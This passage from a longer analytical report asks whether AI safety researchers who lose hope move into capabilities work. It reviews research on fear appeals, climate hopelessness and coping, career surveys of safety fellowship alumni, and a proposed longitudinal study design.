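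When a person thinks a threat is serious and believes she can act effectively against it, she tries to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, play down the risk or decide that the warning was wrong.

*AGI Ruin* is extremely threatening and gives readers very little they can do about the threat, so the theory implies that many frightened readers would look for relief. Connor Leahy's rumour about lab researchers who took LSD in the desert and returned to work calmer would be a good example, if true. But some readers of "Death with Dignity", which is just as bleak, decided to start working on alignment.

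The evidence for the theory is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether frightening people works at all. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages often changed attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured what people did, and those who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than those who saw a milder one.

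### Hopelessness and action on climate change

Climate change offers a closer comparison, because it is also a threat to everyone that no individual can stop. Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, surveyed 339 adults in Germany and then another 313. She asked how worried and how hopeless they felt about the climate, how they were doing in general, and how often they did things like cutting back on harmful activities, making sacrifices for the environment and urging others to act. She defines hopelessness as expecting a bad outcome and feeling unable to change it, which is nearly the same as what this report calls despair.

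She expected hopeless people to do less, but they did about as much as everyone else. In the first survey, the correlation between hopelessness and action was practically zero, at 0.02. In the second it was weakly positive, at 0.14 for hopelessness about a person's own future and 0.19 for hopelessness about the world's. Worry correlated much more strongly with action, at 0.65 in the first survey. Hopelessness correlated negatively with wellbeing, at −0.30 in the first survey and somewhat more strongly in the second.

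Hopelessness may hold people back a little, but these figures could hide the effect because hopeless people also tended to be worried, and worried people did more. Estimated from the raw correlations that Saalwirth published, the correlation between hopelessness and action among equally worried people is about −0.18 in the first survey and −0.19 in the second. If hopelessness does have this effect, the person most likely to stop is someone like Piotr, who is hopeless but no longer worried.

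Both surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether hopelessness changes behaviour or the other way round. Participants also reported their own good deeds and may have exaggerated them. Saalwirth suggests that some hopeless people act out of moral duty or because others around them do. But it's much easier to keep recycling out of duty than to keep turning down a large salary.

Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, looked at the other side of the question by combining 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which includes both personal action and support for climate policies. On average, hopeful people were slightly more engaged (a correlation of 0.18), but it mattered a great deal what they were hopeful about:

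| What people were hopeful about | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|
| Climate change in general | 0.13 |
| The possibility of taking action themselves | 0.40 |
| Climate change not being a real problem | −0.40 |

The top two rows differ in roughly the way that p and p − q do. General optimism about the outcome was barely associated with engagement, while people who were hopeful about what they themselves could do did much more. The bottom row describes people who feel better because they have decided that nothing is wrong.

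Experiments give less support to the idea that hope causes action. When researchers raised people's hopes, engagement rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the 53rd percentile. With one outlier removed, the experiments that raised hope most didn't raise engagement most. Most participants were students or members of the public, and only one of the 46 studies looked at climate activists. A short message may still matter to someone who has devoted her career to a subject, even if it does little to people who rarely think about it.

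### How climate scientists carry on

Climate scientists are a better match for safety researchers, because they know the bad news in detail and have built their careers around it. Earth.Org's *'Impossible Not to Feel Hopeless'* (2024) reports on a Guardian survey of 380 senior authors and editors who had worked for the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and 77% of them expected at least 2.5°C of warming. According to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024), many felt hopeless, angry and scared, but many also said the fight had to continue because every fraction of a degree avoided would spare people suffering.

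Some climate scientists had reasons to keep working that didn't depend on success. Common Dreams quotes Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller in Mexico, who said that scientists keep going so that powerful people "cannot say that they didn't know", a goal they can meet even if no one acts on their warnings.

*A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) reviews about 20 publications on how climate scientists cope. In one survey of 92 IPCC authors, 61% said climate change caused them anxiety, grief or distress, and 21% felt this often. Some scientists kept their work separate from the rest of their lives, and one was amazed at how much they could know and still put aside. Others joked grimly about climate change, or took breaks from the news and came back ready to fight.

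A few scientists had accepted that humanity had lost the battle and said this brought them inner peace. Their interviewer questioned whether this was acceptance or resignation. Calabria and Marks think it looks more like acceptance, because resignation usually brings hopelessness and more distress. The difference matters for motivation because someone who has accepted the likely outcome may keep working, and more calmly, while someone who is resigned to it may stop trying.

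Scientists who know most about the climate also seem to be more active. *Actions speak louder than words*, a paper in favour of scientific activism, cites a survey in which climate researchers reported twice as many civic actions on average as other scientists. Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, in *Climate change engagement of scientists*, surveyed 9,220 scientists in 115 countries and found that many had changed their own habits but fewer had taken up advocacy or activism. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* reports that 47% of scientists would join a legal protest and 23% had done so, while 45% would engage in civil disobedience and 10% had done so. Scientists who held back mentioned lack of time, fear for their reputations, anxiety and burnout.

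None of these surveys of scientists linked a person's hopelessness to what that person did. They also missed anyone who had despaired and left science.

A bigger problem with applying the climate studies to AI is that climate researchers rarely have a well-paid offer from the industry they fear. A frontier lab may badly want a safety researcher, and it can offer her a job much like her old one. The climate studies therefore offer some evidence about whether people who lose hope stop trying, but almost none about whether they would go to work for the industry they fear.

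Global warming can be more or less severe, so a climate scientist who has given up on limiting it to 1.5°C can still work to prevent 3°C. Many AI pessimists think humanity will either survive or not, which leaves no second-best target. Despair should therefore damage motivation more in AI safety than in climate science, unless people adopt a goal like Yudkowsky's "dignity", which they can add to even while losing.

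### What safety researchers report

There is very little data on how safety researchers feel. Halle, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of around 80 people who work on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Halle doesn't say how participants were recruited or how many of them worked on AI, and people who feel burned out may be more likely to answer a survey about burnout. Another reader asked how the figures compared with other industries. Without that comparison, they can't be attributed to AI.

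The rest of the evidence comes from people who chose to write about their feelings online, so it can show what some of them experience but not how common those experiences are. One reader of "Death with Dignity" said the essay made them cry. The same reader guessed that expecting doom badly hurts between 10% and 40% of AI researchers, but that range is not a research finding.

Isolation is a common theme. An organiser in Australia interviewed 35 people who worked on AI safety or wanted to, and noticed a tinge of sadness in many of the conversations. The organiser began considering shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne, partly to help people feel better. Secrecy can isolate even people who have plenty of colleagues. In another discussion, someone complained that researchers can't talk to an outside therapist about work that is confidential or that they consider too dangerous to share. A reader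 objected to having colleagues provide the support instead, saying that combining a person's research group with her mental health support is a recipe for a cult.

Insecure funding causes money worries, and researchers can also see it as a judgment on their work. When a funder turns down Mira's proposal, she loses a salary and may conclude that somebody knowledgeable thinks her work isn't worth paying for. She may take this as evidence that p − q is close to zero, even if the funder had only run out of money. Abram Demski evidently didn't take it that way, since he went back to his research after a month without a job or a grant.

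Short timelines, the belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon, affect both expectancy and rest. A researcher who expects it in three years must rule out any project that needs ten. She may also feel that she shouldn't take a three-week holiday, because it would use about 2% of the time she thinks is left. One forum writer advised people who were cramming AI knowledge out of stress to stop, and to help in some way other than front-line work. The advice is sensible for the individual, but it also means that the people who feel the danger most strongly are among those who leave technical research.

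Other writers describe ways to keep working without optimism. One found that he could expect certain doom, feel at peace and still work hard to prevent it. He credited meditation and compared his attitude to enjoying a video game that players are bound to lose. He said this might be a fluke and might soon change. Someone replied that they were better motivated by righteous fury at the people causing the danger. A climate activist wrote that despair had left members of their movement unable to act, and that the movement now asks people which kinds of action they find rewarding enough to keep up for ten years. In the activist's experience, people don't need optimism to find the sort of hope that makes them act.

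### Catching pessimism from colleagues

Most researchers estimate how likely doom is by reading the same essays and asking people they admire. This is reasonable when the question is so hard, but they risk counting one opinion several times.

Suppose Tom starts at even odds of disaster and meets five gloomy colleagues. He treats each one's opinion as evidence that doubles the odds. If the five reached their views separately, the odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If all five got their view from one essay, Tom has only one piece of evidence and should stop at 2 to 1, or about 67%. He can't easily tell which is the case, because colleagues don't usually say where their opinions came from and may not remember.

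Nobody seems to have measured how much of the field's pessimism researchers pick up from each other. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers don't think the field is on track, and that they are good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues find promising. People who know each other's opinions that well have probably influenced each other, but they might also agree because they have seen the same evidence.

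Despair may spread more easily than pessimism. A newcomer who hears that a brilliant person tried for twenty years and failed learns something about the problem, but she may also conclude that someone like her has no chance, even though a fresh approach might be what the field lacks. MIRI's critics had this in mind when they said its announcement had demoralised young researchers. Optimism can spread through a lab too, so Tom would have the same trouble if his five colleagues were all cheerful.

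### Telling burnout from despair

Burnout and despair can both make a person stop work, but different things relieve them. Owen, who quit after two years of deadlines and a bad manager, needed sleep, shorter hours and a better manager. With those, he might still be in AI safety. Piotr already goes home at five, and a three-week vacation wouldn't change his belief that his work is useless. He needs a reason to think it isn't, such as a new result, a better project or a convincing argument that he is too pessimistic about the odds.

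An employer could use this as a rough test. If a researcher says her work is pointless, but says so less after a proper break and a secure contract, exhaustion probably caused much of her hopelessness. One of the climate scientists in Calabria and Marks's review found that time away from the news let her rededicate herself to the fight, even though the climate hadn't improved. If the researcher's belief is just as strong after the break, time off won't change it.

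The two can also make each other worse. A tired person gets less done, sees fewer results and has more reason to think she makes no difference. The 45% in Halle's figures who had thought of cutting back or leaving could include people like Owen, people like Piotr and people like both.

### When hope is easier to live with

One essayist, who still works on alignment and finds it hard to say why, has seen people cope with despair in several ways. Some keep working although it is wearing them out, and others leave. Still others change what they believe about the danger, deciding that superintelligence will never arrive or that alignment is easy and everything is going well.

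People in the last two groups may have found good arguments, since both views have respectable ones. But a frightened person who feels powerless also has a motive to accept those arguments whether or not they are good, because believing them would make her feel better. She can have this motive without any financial incentive, whereas Jan Kulveit describes beliefs that shift to suit a well-paid job.

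This suggests a longer route from despair to capabilities work. Suppose Ruth loses hope, has a miserable year, and then comes to believe that AI will probably turn out fine. She feels much better and no longer has a reason to refuse a lab's offer, so she accepts one. Losing hope started this process, but she is sincerely optimistic by the time she changes jobs. A survey that reached her only after the move would count her as someone who joined a lab because she thought AI was safe.

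## What surveys and career records show

Identifying researchers who lost hope and then moved to capabilities work, as Ruth did, requires asking about their hopes before they move and finding out what they do afterwards. The best available surveys cover either where safety researchers work or what they think, but not both. They can still be used to estimate rough limits on how many people train for safety work and end up in capabilities work.

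### The MATS survey of 2024

MATS is a programme in which people new to AI safety do research for a few months with an experienced mentor. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed participants from its first four rounds, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied.

Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which means limiting the harm a misbehaving model could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4% said they were working on capabilities.

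But 1.4% of 72 is one person. If the 72 were a random sample from a large group of similar people, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 7.5%. (This is an exact 95% confidence interval. If the true share were 7.5%, a sample of 72 would contain one capabilities worker or none only 2.5% of the time.)

MATS originally gave the figure as 7%, when it counted five people. It then removed two who hadn't finished the programme in time to belong in the survey. Two of the remaining three replied late, in September 2024, so the 1.4% figure excludes them too. Including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thinks that would be misleading because several other alumni also replied late, and it is right that a fair count has to treat all late replies alike. Still, the figure is not very reliable, because it can be 1.4%, 4.1% or 7% depending on which of four people are counted.

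MATS also published how the three described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at a start-up incubator, which many people would call safety work. None of them said why they had chosen their job.

Respondents decided for themselves which boxes to tick. Those on safety teams at labs generally ticked alignment, and some also ticked capabilities. Someone like Lena, who drifted into product work and still thinks of it as safety research, would probably have ticked alignment.

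### The alumni who didn't reply

If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't reply. Some were probably busy, but people who moved to capabilities work may not want to tell a safety programme about it, so the 85 could include more capabilities workers than the 72 did.

If 10% of the 85 worked on capabilities, that would be eight or nine people. Adding the one who replied gives about 6% of all alumni. The table shows the result for other guesses.

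| Share of non-respondents working on capabilities | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 17% |

Later figures from MATS make the lower half of the table more plausible. In its call for applications to its ninth round, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. It gave about the same figure when recruiting for summer 2026, after it had trained 446 people. In an online discussion, someone at MATS said that its long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

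If the 80% and the eight-to-one ratio describe the same people, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. But the two figures could come from different years or use different job categories. The share in the 2024 group would be 10% only if about 17% of those who didn't reply to the survey were doing capabilities work.

### A second MATS survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. If it contacted all the roughly 450 people it had trained by then, about 27% responded.

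The results appear in an unsigned analysis on a website outside MATS's own domain, part of a set meant to help MATS choose future participants. A copy from May 2026 says that the summer 2026 round "ran", although that summer had hardly begun. But MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, a companion piece, draws on application details that an outsider would have trouble getting. The site is probably an internal working document written partly in advance, and its numbers deserve less trust than those MATS has published under its own name.

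The numbers also have problems. The main table covers 106 of the 123 respondents and gives percentages for each round. Those percentages work out to about 86 people at a frontier lab (81%) and about 101 at an AI safety organisation (95%), so at least 81 people must be in both columns. Some overlap makes sense, because a member of Anthropic's safety team could fairly go in either. But the written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" across the rounds, while no round in the table is below 83%.

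The 81% at frontier labs is also surprisingly high. When MATS advertised its ninth round, it said more than 200 alumni in total worked across the labs, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, METR and several other organisations. The survey answers may have been sorted incorrectly, or the people who replied may have been very unusual. According to the analysis, the survey attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni.

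Even an accurate count of people at frontier labs wouldn't show how many work on safety, such as looking for deception in models, and how many work on capabilities, such as making models larger. Someone who believes the popular claim could therefore take the 81% as a mass move to the labs, while MATS could take it as proof that its program fills the labs' safety teams.

The survey also came too early for many of the people in it. About a third of the 106 were in the eighth round, which took place that same summer, so they had hardly had time to start a career in safety, let alone lose hope and change jobs.

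### Looking people up

Researchers can partly make up for missing survey replies by looking people up. In January 2024 BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, sent a survey to the 342 people who had been offered places on a 2022 alignment course that its staff ran while working for another organisation. It also searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety work.

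BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were working on it roughly full time two years later. It thinks most of a group of 20 would not have gone into AI safety without the course, because they had shown no interest in such a career when they applied.

This method finds people in safety jobs even if they didn't answer the survey. But BlueDot didn't report what the other 219 were doing, so some may have been training models and others working outside AI.

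BlueDot's figures also contain a small hint about who stays. BlueDot describes the increase from 18 people to 123 as 105 particular newcomers. If that is right, all of the original 18 were still there two years later. With so few people, the true rate of leaving could still be as high as about 18% over two years. And if BlueDot simply subtracted one total from the other, some of the original 18 may have left without showing up in the figures.

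In the most useful count so far, an analyst went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, about a third of them from MATS. The analyst estimated that around 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs and were not explicitly on a safety team.

The estimate is rough because the analyst made it quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of safety work. Some of the 30 may be lawyers or security staff, who don't do capabilities work. The estimate also leaves out people who do capabilities work at smaller companies, and people on safety teams whose projects have turned into products. But it doesn't depend on who chose to answer a survey, and it is the same order of magnitude as the 6% from the table above.

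Other programmes publish only their success rates. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy, gives a figure of 70% (58 out of 83). An evaluation specialist who checked 17 programmes found that only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison with rejected applicants.

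That comparison matters because the popular claim is about safety researchers in particular. MATS asked the members of its winter 2023–24 round what they would have done that winter without the programme. About 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and one guessed they would have become a research engineer at an AI lab. If 5% of a group went into capabilities work but 15% would have done so without safety training, the training would have kept people out of capabilities work.

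MATS alumni may also be harder to tempt with money than most people. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without pay.

### What alignment researchers think of capabilities work

In 2024, AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers about their beliefs, not their jobs. According to *Survey for alignment researchers*, the form was anonymous and took 10 to 15 minutes, and AE Studio gave $40 to a safety organisation for each researcher who filled it in. About 125 did, nearly all after seeing the request on the forum LessWrong. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more.

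These researchers doubted that their field was on track, but they tended to disagree that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, or that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Yet roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

AE Studio suspects that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research can hardly speed it up. That would be a mild form of the argument that someone else will build AI anyway. But respondents may just think the benefits of alignment research outweigh the harm of advancing capabilities. Either way, accepting that side effect is very different from taking a job training larger models. The support for a slowdown suggests that most respondents still cared how fast AI arrives.

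The respondents expected their colleagues to see safety and capabilities as incompatible, but most didn't. A researcher who makes this mistake expects more disapproval for moving to capabilities work than she would get, so she has an extra reason to keep the move quiet. This could make such moves look rarer than they are.

AE Studio's survey shows that many people can doubt their field's chances and keep working in it, at least for a while. It can't show how many doubted their field's chances and then left, because it included only people who still considered themselves alignment researchers. Its question about the field's prospects also measures pessimism rather than despair.

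AE Studio has released the anonymous survey data, so anyone could easily compare respondents' pessimism with their views on capabilities research. If despair makes people more willing to do capabilities work, the most pessimistic respondents should be the least bothered by research that advances capabilities. A correlation wouldn't prove that anyone changes jobs, but the lack of one would count slightly against the popular claim that safety researchers who lose hope move to capabilities work.

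### Staff who leave the labs

Most people in the MATS and BlueDot figures were early in their careers. The popular claim is at least as much about experienced researchers, such as the safety staff who have left OpenAI, and the alumni figures don't show where those people went.

A complete list of departures would be much better evidence than a set of well-known cases, but it would still need a comparison with departures from other teams. Suppose 20 people leave a lab's safety team over two years and eight of them join rival labs. If six of the eight join safety teams there, at most two can have moved to capabilities work at a rival. And if 12 of every 20 people who leave the first lab's other research teams also join rivals, safety staff are less likely than their colleagues to do so.

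Figures on how many people move between companies have the same weakness. Jacob Coxon left a pretraining job at OpenAI for another at Anthropic. In a count of staff moves, he would look the same as an alignment researcher who left OpenAI to join a safety team at Anthropic.

Resignation counts are misleading when teams are growing. A team that loses 12 people in two years has lost 20% of its members a year if it averaged 30 people, but only 6% if it averaged 100. And if most of the 100 joined in the past few months, few have had time to become disillusioned.

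### How much of the popular claim anyone has measured

The popular claim has four parts, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

None of these surveys measured whether pessimists leave safety work more often than hopeful people do. MATS and BlueDot recorded people's jobs but not how hopeful they were, while AE Studio recorded hope but not jobs. One person in the MATS survey, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, came close to describing despair and was "starting to doubt that my counterfactual impact would be good". The cause seems to have been a lack of suitable jobs and the stress of short grants rather than a belief that AI would kill everyone. MATS doesn't report what the person did next.

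The share of leavers who go to capabilities work depends heavily on which figures are right. In the 2024 survey, 16 of the 72 respondents were not in alignment work, and one of those 16 (about 6%) worked on capabilities. In the later figures, 20% of alumni were outside safety and about 10% of all alumni worked on capabilities, which would be half of those outside. Some of these people never had a safety job after the programme, so they did not leave one.

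None of these surveys tests whether despair causes safety researchers to move to capabilities work, and a shortage of safety jobs could produce the same pattern. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If safety organisations can't hire them all, some will take whatever jobs the labs offer while still feeling hopeful about alignment.

Ten percent of MATS's 446 participants would be about 45 people. That is 0.4% of the roughly 10,600 employees outside safety in Parmy Olson's count of four companies, but 12% of the 373 in safety, so the loss to safety again looks larger than the gain to capabilities.

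The person at MATS who gave the eight-to-one ratio thinks one new safety researcher probably does enough good to offset the harm from about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they say 10 "isn't crazy". Even at 10, the eight people in safety would do 80 times as much good as the one in capabilities does harm. This is one person's guess, and MATS wants to show its work is worthwhile.

Averages like these may also miss the outsized effect of one person. Others in the same discussion pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of earlier efforts to interest people in the dangers of AI. If one of the 45 starts the next such company, the other 44 will hardly change the group's total effect. Someone replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the whole movement to prevent a catastrophe as a benefit.

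### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would survey safety researchers about their beliefs while they were still doing safety work, then follow all of them for several years. It would include people at labs, nonprofits and universities, as well as recent graduates of programmes like MATS. For comparison, it would follow machine-learning researchers of similar age and skill who had never worked on safety.

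Every six months, participants would say how likely they think AI is to go well and how much difference they think their own work makes to that. These questions would separate Ruth from Piotr. Questions about mood and sleep would identify people like Owen, who is burned out but hopeful. Participants would also report what job offers they had received, what the jobs paid, and why they had accepted or refused them. Refused offers, which public profiles don't record, are as informative as accepted ones.

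Surveying researchers every six months would also detect slow changes like Ruth's, because her answers would show that she despaired before she became optimistic.

The study should classify jobs by the work people do. Participants could describe how they had spent the past month, and two readers who knew neither their job titles nor their beliefs could estimate how much of that time went to safety and how much to capabilities. The readers would often disagree about projects like RLHF, and the study should report how often. Recording shares of time instead of a single label would show that Lena's work changed while her title stayed the same.

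The researchers would look up people who stopped replying, as BlueDot did, and then try to reach a random sample of them by phone. If 300 people dropped out and the researchers reached 60, of whom 12 worked on capabilities, they could reasonably estimate that about 20% of the 300 did. This estimate would replace the guesses in the table of non-respondents above.

The study would have to be large. If 5% of hopeful researchers and 10% of despairing ones moved to capabilities work over three years, it would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one researcher in five were in despair, it would need about 1,600 people in total, 320 of them despairing. The safety staff of the four companies in Olson's count would be far too few, but one year's fellowship graduates might be enough if most of them took part.

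It is easier to test whether despairing people leave safety work, whatever they do next. If 20% of hopeful people and 30% of despairing ones left within three years, about 290 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

Even this study couldn't fully prove that despair causes the moves, because nobody can assign people to lose hope at random. A bad manager, for example, might make a researcher both despair and want to leave. Comparing applicants who scored just above and just below a programme's or funder's cut-off could help somewhat, because often little but luck separates them. When one senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later, the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten, which is enough to reverse the order of two people with similar scores.

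If applicants who narrowly missed a grant later did capabilities work much more often than those who narrowly got one, rejection would be a likely cause. But rejected applicants miss out on funding as well as encouragement, so researchers would still need to know what each person believed before and after the decision to tell whether losing hope played a part. Single programmes are also too small for this comparison (LASR Labs, for example, takes only 12 to 16 people at a time), so several would have to share their records.

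Researchers may not want to tell their employer or funder that they think their work is pointless, so an independent university group should hold their survey answers and publish nothing that could identify anyone. The group should also announce in advance what it will count as capabilities work, so it can't choose the definition that gives the neatest result.

A study that followed people already in the field would be slow, which is a serious objection when many of them think they have only a few years. Someone at MATS has made a similar argument against choosing the programme's participants at random, saying that weaker participants would waste its best mentors' time and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. A study of people already in the field wouldn't require anyone to choose weaker participants, though, and its first results on who had left could arrive within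 a year.

MATS already has a small part of what the study needs. MATS says its application form for summer 2026 asked people to rank the risks from AI and to say how long they had been involved in AI safety. With the applicants' consent, someone could compare those answers with the jobs the applicants hold in 2029. But the form wasn't designed to measure hope, and a person who thinks AI safety work is futile is unlikely to say so when applying. MATS could ask participants again on the last day of the programme, when they have less reason to hide their views.
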